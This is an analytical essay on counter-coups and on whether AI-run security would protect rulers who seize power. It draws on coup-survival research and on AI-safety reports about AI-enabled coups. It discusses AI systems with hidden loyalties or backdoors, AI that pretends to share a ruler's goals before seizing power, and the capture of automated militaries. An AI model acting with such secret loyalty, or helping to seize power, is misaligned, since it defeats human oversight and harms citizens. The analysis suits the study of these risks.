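# Counter-coups in the months after a seizure of power, and whether AI-run security would prevent them

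## What a counter-coup is, and why AI is expected to prevent it

A counter-coup is a coup against people who have recently seized power. Burkina Faso had one in 2022. On 24 January, officers led by Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba removed the elected president, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, whom they blamed for failing to contain the country's jihadist insurgency. On 30 September, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, an artillery officer who had backed the January coup, removed Damiba on much the same grounds. Damiba resigned two days later and left for Togo, a little over eight months after taking power.

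The soldiers who overthrew Damiba came from the same army that had brought him to power. Someone who takes power with the help of armed people still needs them afterwards to guard the palace and hold the barracks, and they keep their weapons, their commands and their own opinions of him. Several works published in 2025 predict that AI could end this dependence. If machines do the guarding and fighting, and if they obey the ruler, nobody near him could overthrow him as Traoré overthrew Damiba. Whether this prediction is right depends on what causes counter-coups and how much of the security work AI does.

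### Coups and their neighbours

The terms that follow lie close together, and Burkina Faso's recent history supplies cases of most of them.

| Term | Meaning | A case that separates it from its nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | An illegal and overt attempt by people inside the state, usually with armed units, to remove the ruler | Damiba's officers removed Kaboré in January 2022. Crowds drove President Blaise Compaoré from office in October 2014, which makes his fall an uprising. |
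| Counter-coup | A coup against people who have themselves recently seized power, whether by their former partners, by rivals or by supporters of the old government | Traoré's removal of Damiba qualifies. Damiba's removal of Kaboré does not, because Kaboré had won elections. |
| Mutiny | A collective refusal by soldiers to obey, usually over pay, conditions or commanders, with no attempt on the ruler's office | Burkinabè soldiers rioted over unpaid allowances in 2011, and Compaoré stayed president. |
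| Self-coup (in some studies "autocoup") | A seizure by someone already in office, who illegally extends his powers or his term | Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed its Congress with the army's backing in April 1992. A coup would have replaced him. |
| Seizure | The hours or days in which a group takes the top offices and the means of force | General Gilbert Diendéré announced a takeover in September 2015 and gave up within about a week, when regular army units marched on the capital. He never got past the seizure. |
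| Consolidation | The following months or years, in which the new ruler removes the ability of others to overthrow him | Damiba completed his seizure in January 2022 and fell during consolidation. |
| Coup-proofing | Measures by which a ruler makes a coup harder, such as purges, rival forces, surveillance and payments | Compaoré's separate presidential guard was a coup-proofing measure. Consolidation is the period in which a new ruler builds such a guard. |
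| Hazard | The chance that a ruler falls in a given period, among rulers who have lasted until that period | Damiba's fall raises the hazard for the ninth month in office. A plain count of fallen rulers would include him without regard to when he fell. |

Some of these distinctions are blurry. The coup of January 2022 began as something like a mutiny. On 23 January soldiers in several barracks fired into the air and demanded more resources and new army chiefs, and by the next evening officers had announced on television that the president had been removed. The army units that marched against Diendéré in 2015 stopped a coup that was still under way, so they were resisting a seizure of power, not staging a counter-coup. The word "recently" also has no fixed limit in months. Compaoré overthrew Thomas Sankara in October 1987, four years after helping him take power, and after that long a counter-coup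 is hard to distinguish from a coup against an established ruler.

Two kinds of coup-proofing are purges and counterbalancing. In a purge, the ruler dismisses, demotes, arrests or kills officers or officials whom the ruler sees as possible rivals. The Turkish government's mass dismissal of officers after the failed coup of July 2016 is an example. Counterbalancing means setting up separate armed forces that can block one another, as Compaoré did with his guard. Unlike a purge, it leaves possible plotters in the force.

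Hazard, the term most open to misreading, is the share of rulers in power at the start of a period who fall during it. In symbols, h(t) = d(t)/n(t), where n(t) is the number of rulers in power at the start of period t and d(t) is the number who fall during it. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 coup-entry leaders, meaning rulers who came to power through a coup, 20 fall in their first year and 16 in their second. Fewer fall in the second year, but the hazard is still 20 per cent because only 80 were left at the start of it. If 24 fell in the second year instead, the hazard would rise to 30 per cent. A long list of rulers who fell early therefore does not by itself show that the early months are the most dangerous.

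### Three degrees of AI-run security

AI-run security means that AI systems do some or all of the monitoring, policing, guarding or fighting that people would otherwise do. These arrangements differ so much that a claim about one may be false of another.

The most modest arrangement is monitoring, in which human officers keep their weapons and commands while AI systems search their messages, movements and payments for signs of a plot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that would follow if AI sped up research enormously, briefly notes that better surveillance could help to identify and stop a group plotting a coup. That example is about protecting society from people who want to concentrate power, but a ruler who had just seized power could turn the same tools on the officers around him. Monitoring only produces a warning, so a human unit still has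 to make the arrest.

In a second arrangement, AI runs part of the force, such as a robot palace guard or a few drone units alongside a human army. Part of a force can be enough to decide a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Groups this small can succeed when other forces stay out of the fight because they fear bloodshed, are confused about what is happening or believe the matter is already settled. A small automated guard might therefore save a new ruler, but a small human unit that he has not replaced might still bring him down.

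Under near-total replacement, the most extreme case, drones and robots take over from almost all soldiers, police and guards, and no human unit of any size remains. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this case, because one person could then carry out a coup with no human support. Somebody still gives the orders, and somebody still has administrator access, which is the practical ability to change an AI system's instructions, permissions or software, or to switch it off.

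A plotter's needs depend on the security arrangement. Under AI monitoring, he needs armed colleagues and a way to reach them unobserved. If the force mixes human and automated units, he needs some of the human units and a way to defeat or bypass the automated ones. Once machines have replaced nearly all the human units, he needs some control over the machines.

### The prediction, in three versions

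The possibility that soldiers will turn on the ruler is a danger to him but a protection for everyone else. All three works that predict AI will prevent counter-coups offer the prediction as a warning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the argument most directly. It says that dictators today rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow their leader. It cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for this, a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors of how rulers keep office. A dictator would no longer depend on these supporters if AI systems aligned with his commands could perform the key functions of the state. An automated military and police force, designed for total loyalty, would put down uprisings and cement his power. In a later discussion of how a regime might fix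 its values in place for a very long time, the paper adds that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that it could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily. It could also store and copy them unchanged, much as people have preserved constitutions and scriptures.

The same paper also says that automated militaries could make coups more likely. A foreign enemy, a person at the company that builds the systems, or a politician already in office might capture them through political subversion, backdoors, instructions slipped in by an insider, or a cyberattack. This is compatible with the first claim, which concerns human supporters who turn on their leader, not people who get control of his machines. But the first claim alone makes the dictator's position look safer than the paper as a whole supports.

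*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different concern, the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over work that now requires people. It argues that automating the security apparatus (police, intelligence services and military) weakens two ties between a government and human interests. The first is that a government cannot antagonise the apparatus too much, because the apparatus can overthrow it or let others do so. The second is that members of the apparatus can refuse orders, individually or as an organisation. Even totalitarian states need human agents, and the paper regards the standing threat of a coup or an uprising as a check on the worst abuses.

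"Weakens" is more cautious than anything in the dictator passage, and Kulveit and colleagues also attach a condition. They say a state might prefer AI to human officials partly because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. They also doubt that any particular ruler will end up better off. In some of their scenarios, the decisions of an AI-run state drift away from what its citizens and politicians want, so ending the coup threat would not necessarily leave a human securely in charge.

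Davidson and colleagues write mainly about how a small group could take power. They name three sources of risk: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to very capable AI. They discuss the aftermath only briefly, but they make strong claims about it. A coup leader who had needed human supporters could later replace them all, even his closest allies, with loyal AI. He could then do whatever he wanted, and might stay in power indefinitely. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work.

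They do allow for exceptions. If the leader controls only one country, other states might prevent him from holding it forever. If his AI systems only pretend to share his goals, his coup may succeed for a while, until the systems seize power.

### The argument in four premises

Drawn together and applied to a ruler who has just taken power, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A counter-coup needs armed people inside the state who turn on the ruler.
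2. AI can do those people's work.
3. The AI obeys the ruler and nobody else.
4. The AI is in place when the danger is greatest.

Therefore AI-run security removes the danger of a counter-coup.

None of the three works sets the argument out like this. The numbered version is narrower than their texts in some places and more demanding in others.

Davidson and colleagues discuss soldiers, civil servants and the workforce at large, and Kulveit and colleagues add taxpayers and the courts. A government may need all of these groups to function, but clerks and taxpayers do not overthrow a ruler by force. Premise 1 is narrower. It covers only people with weapons and a place inside the state, and it requires them to turn on the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that security forces stand aside while somebody else acts. This fits the premise less neatly, because somebody else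 must then do the attacking.

Premise 2 is about capability. Davidson and colleagues, who give the fullest account, say it would require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace human soldiers completely. In April 2025 they described this as far beyond the systems of the time. They expect competition between militaries to drive adoption once the technology exists. They also cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the cost of running a humanoid robot, then about $18 an hour, could fall below $1 an hour once production grows.

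The premise means different things depending on how much of security AI runs. If AI only monitors, it does the work of informers, and the armed people remain in place. The argument must then also claim that plotters cannot act before the system exposes them and somebody stops them. If the force is mixed, the argument must claim that the automated part can defeat or deter the human part. Only near-total replacement of human forces fits the four premises as they stand.

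All three works state premise 3 as a condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* refers to AI "aligned with the commands of the dictator", and Davidson and colleagues refer to AI that is "singularly loyal". The numbered version asserts it as a premise, which therefore needs defending, and it contains two claims. The first is that the AI obeys the ruler. Davidson and colleagues describe how this might happen without any grand plan. Under the threat of war, a military might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots would carry out his illegal orders. The second claim is that the AI obeys nobody else. This would be false if someone hacked the systems, or if they had a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent owner.

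Several safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend would deliberately make premise 3 false. They want military AI that refuses illegal orders, and command arrangements under which no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also propose human-controlled off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. A ruler whose forces had these safeguards would not have the obedient army assumed in the argument.

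Premise 4 is the largest addition to what the three works say. They describe what AI could do for a ruler who has it, but none of them compares when it would arrive with the months in which a new ruler is most exposed. In most of the routes to power through military AI that Davidson and colleagues describe, the state has already deployed autonomous forces widely, and the usurper takes them over. In the remaining route, he secretly builds such a force beforehand. In both cases, he has autonomous forces from his first day in power. But Davidson and colleagues also describe more traditional coups, in which human officers seize power and AI supplies advice, propaganda or hacking. A leader who takes power this way still has to replace the people who put him there. They write that automation could "subsequently" allow this, but they don't say how long it would take. Damiba was overthrown eight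 months after he took power. The premise also assumes that the danger peaks early, which coup researchers dispute.

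## Are rulers most at risk just after they take power?

Damiba fell in his ninth month, and research on how long rulers last gives some support to the idea that a new ruler is in most danger about then or sooner. In *Time and Power in Africa*, Bienen and van de Walle (1989) studied a region where some leaders fell quickly and others lasted remarkably long. They used life tables, which count how many leaders are still in power after each successive period, and hazard models, which estimate how the risk of losing power changes with time and with the circumstances of a leader or his country. The risk fell as time in office grew, and differences between countries and between leaders had little effect on this pattern. How long a leader had already ruled was the best predictor of whether he would lose power in a given period.

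Rulers leave office in many ways, so a hazard rate that counts every departure mostly measures departures other than coups. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) traced 773 people who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Coups removed 149 of them, about one in five. Another 378 left voluntarily, and smaller numbers died in office or were removed by protests, rebels, assassins, foreign states or legal manoeuvres.

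Leaders with similar survival rates can also lose power in different ways. About 60 per cent of those who came in by coup, civil war or protest were still in office three years later, not significantly different from the rate for leaders chosen by regular procedures. But rival coalitions were more likely to remove the regularly chosen leaders, while leaders who had overthrown a whole government were more likely to resign. Bienen and van de Walle could therefore be right that a ruler's overall risk of losing power falls over time, even if the risk of a coup stays level or rises.

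In 1990 John Londregan and Keith Poole wrote about a "coup trap", the idea that one coup greatly raises the chance of another attempt. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, notes that more than a third of all coups since 1950 took place in the ten countries with the most attempts, and reads this as a cycle in which each success encourages the next plot. The same clustering would appear if some countries had lasting conditions that favour coups, such as poverty or a divided army. Under either explanation, clustering by country doesn't show that rulers are most at risk just after they take power, because a country could have a coup every six years without its rulers being in special danger in their first six months.

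Philip Roessler's 2011 article *The Enemy Within*, on coups and civil war in Africa, addresses the question more directly. According to Sudduth's summary in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016), Roessler claims that new leaders face a higher threat of coups than other leaders because the way they took power made them more enemies, and that they shut rival groups out of the regime to reduce the threat. The argument for AI-run security depends on the risk being highest early on, but Sudduth set out to show that Roessler's claim is mistaken.

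### Rulers who came in by coup

Sudduth's data cover 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Each entry records whether a coup removed a particular leader in a particular year. She compared leaders who had taken power in coups with those who had come to power in other ways, and adjusted for national income, economic growth, military spending, regime type, the presence of a political party and earlier failed coups.

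Leaders who took power in a coup were at first less likely than other dictators to be removed by one. Their risk started low and climbed quickly, while other dictators faced their highest risk at the beginning. The difference was statistically significant until about the third year.

The size of the gap follows from her simplest model:

ln(odds ratio) = −1.137 + 0.654 × ln(t)

Here t is the number of years in power. The odds are the chance of removal by coup in a year divided by the chance of no such removal, and the odds ratio compares coup-entry leaders with other dictators who have been in power for the same time. In the first year ln(t) is zero, so the ratio is e to the power of −1.137, or 0.32, which means a coup-entry leader's odds of losing power to a coup were about a third of another dictator's. The ratio rises to 0.50 in the second year and 0.66 in the third, and reaches 1 just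 before the sixth. Beyond the third year, the estimates are too uncertain to show that either group had higher odds.

These ratios compare small numbers. For an otherwise typical dictator, Sudduth's predicted chance of removal by coup stays below about 2.5 per cent a year in both groups. Her evidence for the gap between the groups is stronger than her evidence that risk declines for dictators who had not come in by coup, because that estimated decline is small enough to be chance.

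Coups removed dictators more often in Bolivia than anywhere else in the data, so Sudduth also ran a version of the model with a separate term for Bolivia. The first-year odds ratio fell from 0.31 to 0.21, which made new leaders who had entered by coup look safer. Part of the apparent danger of entering by coup had been the danger of ruling Bolivia, the same ambiguity that affects the coup trap.

Sudduth's explanation is that officers learn something about a new ruler's support from the coup that brought him to power. An officer who dislikes the ruler rarely knows how many of his colleagues would join a plot, because people hide such opinions from a ruler who can punish them. After a successful coup, officers at least know that the new ruler had enough armed support to beat the old one. Undecided officers conclude that another coup would probably fail, and they wait. This information goes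 out of date, and after a few years nobody can assume that the people who carried out the coup still support the ruler.

This reasoning fits some coups better than others. The 1981 coup in Ghana showed that ten soldiers could seize power if the rest of the army stayed out of the way, which might encourage other plotters. It did not show that most of the army supported the soldiers' leader, Jerry Rawlings. Zhu records that Rawlings later suppressed three more coup attempts. Because he survived them all, the case is consistent with Sudduth's finding about removals, but it fits poorly with her explanation of why they are rare.

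Sudduth also found that leaders who took power in coups purge officers most often in their first years. These purges might explain the low early risk, but the early advantage remained when she included purges in the model. That counts against this explanation, although a yes-or-no record of purges cannot capture how thorough they were.

### Overthrowing a regime or only its leader

Sudduth returned to the question with Curtis Bell, using more leaders, a longer period and a finer classification. They distinguish regime-changing coups, which significantly and immediately alter political institutions or the nature of executive power, from reshuffling coups, which put a new person in charge of the existing regime. Of the 773 leaders they studied, 108 came to power in regime-changing coups and 95 in reshuffling coups.

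They expected the show of strength to work only for leaders who overthrow an entire regime, whether by coup, rebellion or mass protest. Such a leader has demonstrated that he has a strong coalition willing to take risks for him, whereas one who displaces a colleague has shown only that he is the strongest member of a divided government. Overall, they estimate that rulers who replaced a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced from power than those who took over through an irregular change within the existing one.

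The results for coups alone are more mixed. The table below gives the estimates as odds relative to rulers who did not come to power by coup, whose figure would be 1. The figures are averages over a ruler's whole tenure.

| How the ruler took power | Odds of removal by a regime-changing coup | Odds of removal by a reshuffling coup |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-changing coup | 0.17 | 1.10 (difference could be chance) |
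| Reshuffling coup | 1.20 (difference could be chance) | 2.21 |

Rulers who overturned a regime were well protected against being overthrown the same way, but not against a reshuffle by their own colleagues. Rulers who took power in a reshuffle were about twice as likely as others to lose it in one. Sudduth and Bell conclude that the coup trap is a succession of reshuffling coups.

Burkina Faso's two coups in 2022 fall outside their period, but they show why the distinction between regime-changing coups and reshuffles matters. Damiba suspended the constitution when he took power in January, so his coup would probably count as regime-changing. Traoré's later coup left a military government in place under a new head, which looks like a reshuffle. Whatever strength Damiba had shown in January did not protect him from an officer who had been on his side.

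Sudduth and Bell also estimate how these dangers change with time, and their results do give some evidence for an early peak. They distinguish removal by an outside coalition, through a regime-changing coup, a rebellion or a protest movement, from the collapse of the ruler's own coalition, which in their data means 83 reshuffling coups and 19 removals by legal means. They measure both risks against the chance of staying in power. For rulers who had replaced a whole regime, the risk from outsiders was about 2.8 times as high in the fifth year as in the first, while the risk from the ruler's own coalition was less than half as high. Both trends are statistically significant.

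For these rulers, the danger from partners started high and then fell. Counter-coups by former partners mostly belong in this category, so this result is more relevant here than the overall coup rate. It needs some caution, because the category includes the legal removals and the model imposes a smooth curve on each risk. A separate model of reshuffling coups alone gives much the same result. The risk fell with time for rulers who had not come to power by coup, and at a similar estimated rate for those who had done so by a regime-changing coup. It hardly fell at all for rulers who had themselves come to power by reshuffle.

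### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because studies measure different risks. Bienen and van de Walle found that a ruler's overall risk of losing power falls with time, while Sudduth found that, for rulers who took power in a coup, the risk of being removed by another coup rises at first. Both findings can be true of the same rulers if the risk of losing power in other ways falls fast enough to outweigh the rising risk of a coup.

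"Low" risk in her results also partly means lower than the risk facing other new dictators, many of whom were in a weak position. Sudduth and Bell give the example of Isabel Perón, who succeeded her husband as president of Argentina. She inherited the office without having to show that anyone would fight for her, faced several coup attempts and lost power in less than two years. A leader who took power in a coup could be safer than an heir like Perón and still face a considerable risk of another coup.

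Roessler's claim concerns the threat of a coup, while Sudduth counts only coups that succeeded. The two are linked by a simple product:

chance of removal by coup = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose two rulers each face at most one coup attempt a year. The first has a 10 per cent chance of facing an attempt, and one attempt in five succeeds. The second has a 4 per cent chance, and half of the attempts succeed. Both then have the same 2 per cent chance of being removed that year. New rulers might therefore have many enemies, as Roessler holds, and still rarely lose to them. Rawlings's three failed challengers would add to a count of attempts but not to a count of removals.

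If Sudduth is right that officers hold back because they have just seen the new ruler win, attempts should be rare early on as well as unsuccessful. If early attempts are common but usually fail, rulers are surviving for some other reason, such as alert guards or badly prepared plotters. Counting attempts by month would help to separate these possibilities. It would also help in judging AI-run security, since AI monitoring is supposed to catch plotters before they act, while a robot guard is supposed to defeat them when they do.

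The most serious limitation is that Sudduth's data, and Sudduth and Bell's, are yearly, while the question is about months. Damiba's whole period in office would fit into a single yearly entry. Suppose a new ruler faces a 3 per cent risk of losing power in each of his first two months and 0.2 per cent in each of the next ten. His chance of surviving the first year is 0.97² × 0.998¹⁰, or about 92.2 per cent, so his risk for the year is about 7.8 per cent. If the monthly risk in the second year is a steady 0.78 per cent, the risk for that year is about 9 per cent. Annual data would show the risk rising from the first year to the second, even though each of the first two months was nearly four times as dangerous as any month in the second year.

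Some datasets also leave out the rulers who fell soonest. Sudduth and Bell include only people who held power for at least a week, and they set aside 93 leaders whom they regard as placeholders. They report that putting the placeholders back does not substantially change their main findings. Zhu measures tenure in days, which ought to allow a closer look at the first months, but excludes anyone who lasted less than 180 days because, in Zhu's view, these leaders never consolidated power and would exaggerate the risk facing leaders who took power in coups. That makes sense in a comparison of established rulers, but it removes the rulers needed to tell whether the first six months are the most dangerous.

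The studies also cover different populations. Bienen and van de Walle looked at Africa up to the 1980s. Sudduth looked at dictatorships worldwide from 1969, and Sudduth and Bell covered 1950 to 2016. A pattern found in one of these populations may not hold in another, though the difference in what the researchers counted is more obvious than the difference in where they looked.

On this evidence, after a ruler overthrows a regime, the danger from his own colleagues is probably greatest in his first year, but the danger of a second regime-changing coup probably is not. Neither finding shows which months of that year are the most dangerous.

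### How the hazard can fall when no ruler becomes safer

Where the hazard does fall, as in Bienen and van de Walle's result, rulers may be getting safer as they gain experience, reward supporters and remove enemies. But the hazard for a group can also fall because the most vulnerable rulers lose power first, so a falling hazard does not by itself show that individual rulers become safer.

Take 100 new rulers. Half of them are fragile and face a 10 per cent hazard every month. The other half are secure and face 1 per cent. Nobody's hazard ever changes. In the first month the expected number of falls is five among the fragile rulers and half a ruler among the secure ones, so the hazard for the whole group is 5.5 per cent. After that the mixture changes. At the start of month t, 50 × 0.9^(t−1) fragile rulers and 50 × 0.99^(t−1) secure ones are left, and the group's hazard is

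h(t) = (0.10 × 0.9^(t−1) + 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1)) / (0.9^(t−1) + 0.99^(t−1))

| Start of month | Fragile rulers left | Secure rulers left | Fragile share of the group | Group hazard in that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 14.1 | 44.3 | 24% | 3.2% |
| 25 | 4.0 | 39.3 | 9% | 1.8% |

The group's hazard falls by two thirds in two years, but a fragile ruler who reaches month 25 is in exactly as much danger as on his first day. The fall in the last column is therefore not evidence that new rulers consolidate their power quickly.

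Researchers try to deal with this by adjusting for differences they can observe, such as income or regime type. Bienen and van de Walle found that the characteristics of countries and leaders made little difference to their curve. This counts against explanations based on the characteristics they measured, but does less to rule out differences that are hard to measure, such as how much a ruler's fellow officers secretly resent him. Sudduth and Bell's finding that danger from the ruler's own coalition falls with time is open to the same doubt. The danger might fall because partners settle down, or because rulers with treacherous partners lose power early and leave the data.

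Selection of this kind cannot easily explain Sudduth's result. If every leader who took power in a coup faced a constant or falling risk of being removed by one, coups would tend to remove the most vulnerable first, and the average risk among those still in office would fall. Sudduth found that it rose. The risk must therefore have risen for at least some individual rulers, unless those with little to fear from coups were quickly leaving office in other ways. This makes the rising part of her curve better evidence about individual rulers than a falling curve would be.

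If rulers really do become safer with time, a ruler who hopes to replace his guards with machines mainly needs to get through the early period, and a security system that arrives afterwards does little for him. If the decline in risk comes from selection, a fragile ruler needs protection just as badly in his third year as in his first month, but he may not last that long. In the example, 72 per cent of the fragile rulers have fallen by the end of the first year, so a system that takes a year to install comes too late for most of the people who need it. By contrast, Sudduth's rising curve implies that rulers who came in by coup have a few years to prepare while their risk is relatively low, at least from coups outside their own circle.

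### Which past rulers would an AI-enabled usurper resemble?

All of these figures describe people who took power with human help. Whether they apply to a seizure that relies on AI depends on which past rulers the new ruler resembles. The most obvious choice is between rulers who came in by coup and rulers who carried out self-coups.

Zhu compares leaders who came in by coup with those who carried out self-coups, using a new dataset of 83 attempted self-coups between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, those who came in by coup stayed for about 6.6 years on average, and those who carried out self-coups stayed for about 9.4 years afterwards. Zhu expected such a gap because a self-coup leader already holds office, his institutions keep running, and it is clear who will be in charge. A leader who comes in by coup has openly broken the law and may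 have to build a government while his partners are still competing for position.

Closer analysis weakened the evidence for this gap. Zhu compared both groups with leaders who had come to office by regular means and counted only forced exits, which include coups, assassinations and resignations under pressure. In a model that used conditions at the time of entry, coup-entry leaders had 1.77 times the hazard of regular leaders, which was a statistically significant difference. Self-coup leaders had 1.21 times the hazard, which could be due to chance. Zhu put more trust in a model that updated economic and political conditions over time, where the ratios were 1.26 for coup-entry leaders and 1.22 for self-coup leaders. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1 or from the other.

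Zhu concludes that the type of regime a leader governs matters more than how he took power. Leaders of military regimes had about three times the hazard of leaders in states run by a dominant party, and leaders of personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one man, had 1.78 times the hazard. But coups often create military regimes, so adjusting for the type of regime may remove part of the coup's effect. Leaders who took power in a coup did not do clearly worse than other leaders of similar regimes, but the coup may still have increased their risk.

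The two averages also start from different points. Zhu counts a coup-entry leader's time from the day of the coup, but a self-coup leader's time only from the day his lawful term would have ended. By then he has usually governed for years, and the comparison leaves out anyone who fell earlier. In Peru, a group of officers tried and failed to overthrow Fujimori seven months after his self-coup. His original term ran until July 1995, so Zhu's count would start well after that attempt. The 9.4-year average is therefore a poor guide to what happens just after a self-coup.

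Some of the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe closely resemble past seizures of power. A president who uses robots loyal to him to stay on illegally would be carrying out a self-coup, starting with an office, a working administration and some claim to obedience. Officers who use AI only to help with a traditional coup would be like any other leaders who took power by coup. Nothing in the historical record suggests that better planning would make the people who carried the weapons more loyal.

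The hardest case to classify is a small group that takes over an automated army with hardly any human support. The effects would resemble the overthrow of a whole regime, the way of taking power that protected rulers best in Sudduth and Bell's data. But they explain that protection by arguing that victory proves the strength and loyalty of a human coalition, and this group would have almost no coalition. Its victory would prove only that it controlled the machines at the time. Whether that deterred rivals would depend on how long they expected the control to last.

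In one respect, such a ruler would be more like the 20 leaders in the same data whom foreign governments put in power, because they too owed their position to a force that did not come from supporters at home. Twenty cases are too few to show whether rulers of that kind face more or less danger of being overthrown. The comparison is also imperfect because a foreign army has its own commanders, and the usurper's machines might not.

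## Rival factions among those who seized power

Leaders who seize power rarely do it alone. Their partners risk prison or death and expect offices, money and a say in government in return. The leader has good reason to promise these things while he needs help, but once in office he gains by taking them back as soon as he safely can, and his partners know it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a lasting bargain, but the leader cannot guarantee that he will keep his promises, and his partners cannot prove that they will never overthrow him.

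In a democracy, independent courts can enforce some bargains over sharing power. Dictatorships have no such courts, and *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) notes that in the extreme case nobody there can make a binding promise. It illustrates the consequences with a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which each partner has a fixed amount of power and any group stronger than the rest combined can throw the rest out and divide the spoils. The members of the winning group cannot make a binding promise not to throw one another out later.

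With two partners, the stronger removes the weaker, but three partners whose power is 3, 4 and 5 all survive. The partners with 3 and 4 could together throw out the one with 5, but the one with 3 refuses because he would be next. If a fourth partner with 10 joins, the original three, who have 12 between them, throw him out. He could overpower any two of them, so no smaller partnership that included him would be safe. Acemoglu and colleagues compare him to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders arrested and executed in 1953 after Stalin's death.

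Partners with no trust in one another can therefore stay allied if each fears what would happen once the group began to shrink. But the model treats each man's power as fixed, and a ruler can try to increase his own.

### Taking power a little at a time

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a ruler who may try to gain power at his allies' expense, and allies who may respond with a coup. This sequence repeats for as long as he stays in office.

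1. The ruler either keeps to the agreed division of power or takes more than his share, for example by diverting money to a private guard.
2. His allies cannot observe which he has done. They see only signs, such as an unexplained transfer of funds, that may have an innocent explanation.
3. The allies decide whether to stage a coup. It may fail, and failure would cost them dearly.
4. If they hold back and he did take more, he starts the next round stronger, and a coup against him is less likely to succeed.

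This result depends on concealment. If the allies saw every power grab as it happened, they would do best to strike at once, before they lost the ability. The ruler would expect that and leave their share of power alone. Because the allies in fact see only ambiguous signs, they sometimes let a real power grab pass. A coup launched on a false suspicion would risk their comfortable positions for nothing, and each ally may also hope that someone else will take the risk of resisting.

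Small gains in power can add up to protect a ruler from a coup. Suppose, using invented figures, that his allies will attempt a coup only if its chance of success is at least 40 per cent. The chance is 60 per cent when he takes office, and each power grab that goes unpunished lowers it by five percentage points. After five grabs it is 35 per cent, and the allies would not attempt a coup even if they could see everything he did. If each grab has a 20 per cent risk of provoking a coup, his chance of completing all five without facing one is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

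Svolik calls the early stage a contested dictatorship, in which the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him. In an established dictatorship, the ruler has gathered so much power that they no longer can. Rulers who get that far are safer because they have gained power, not merely because weaker rulers have already been removed.

Stalin is the best-known case. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) describes how he began as a minor figure beside more famous revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals in the leadership and brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority. That took him years. A ruler a few months into office would normally still be in a contested dictatorship, where the people around him can remove him.

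### When rulers turn on their partners

Sudduth doubts that secrecy explains much about why officers don't resist purges. Other insiders usually witness a purge, and rulers often want them to. Saddam Hussein announced the names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues. Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song-thaek, at a party meeting. Sudduth argues that officers don't resist because another coup so soon after the last one looks likely to fail, and their chances should improve later. A new ruler should therefore use his first months to remove the people who might later remove him, including those who put him in power.

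To test this, she searched news reports and histories for occasions when a dictator dismissed, demoted or replaced military officers or the civilian heads of the security forces. She counted only cases that appeared political because the victims were popular with other insiders, opposed the ruler's policies or had supposedly plotted against him. She found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years (a leader-year is one leader's time in office during one calendar year).

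Rulers who had come to power by coup began with a burst of purges, and they remained significantly more likely to purge than other dictators until about their sixth year. Other dictators were least likely to purge just after taking office. Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the coup, and the same pattern appeared in a narrower count of 303 leader-years that also left out officers removed for their ties to the old government. Punishment of the losing side therefore does not fully explain the pattern. She treats the narrower count as a stand-in for purges of the ruler's own supporters, although some of the victims may have been rivals who had never supported him.

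One purge was usually not enough, and the more purges a ruler had carried out, the more likely he was to carry out another. But the data cannot be used to choose between her explanation and Svolik's. Public dismissals get into the news, while a ruler who quietly moves money or authority to loyal men may leave no trace. A dataset built from news reports will therefore contain mostly public dismissals, even if quiet power grabs are more common.

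Ministers' risk of dismissal follows a different pattern. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) tracked the cabinets of fifteen African countries between 1960 and 2004. It estimated the risk separately for each country, so that differences between countries would not distort how risk changed over a minister's tenure. A minister's risk typically rose by about half between the first and fifth year under the same leader, and in some countries it later fell.

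They explain the rise in a minister's risk of dismissal by the connections he builds inside the government, which grow faster in a senior post such as defence than in a junior one such as sport. Once he has enough connections to organise a coup, the leader tries to get rid of him before he does. They explain the later fall in risk by what they call "safe dates". After such a date, a minister would stay loyal even if he could stage a coup, because he would be giving up a fairly secure post to lead a new and fragile regime. The leader can then safely keep him.

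Leaders also dismiss ministers for incompetence, or to let someone else profit from the office, and a list of cabinets does not record the reason. Francois and colleagues report that their explanation fits the data better than the alternatives they tried. The difference from Sudduth's early purges makes sense, because an officer who helped carry out a coup has armed followers from the first day, whereas a minister has to build a following.

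### Sudan, 1969 to 1971

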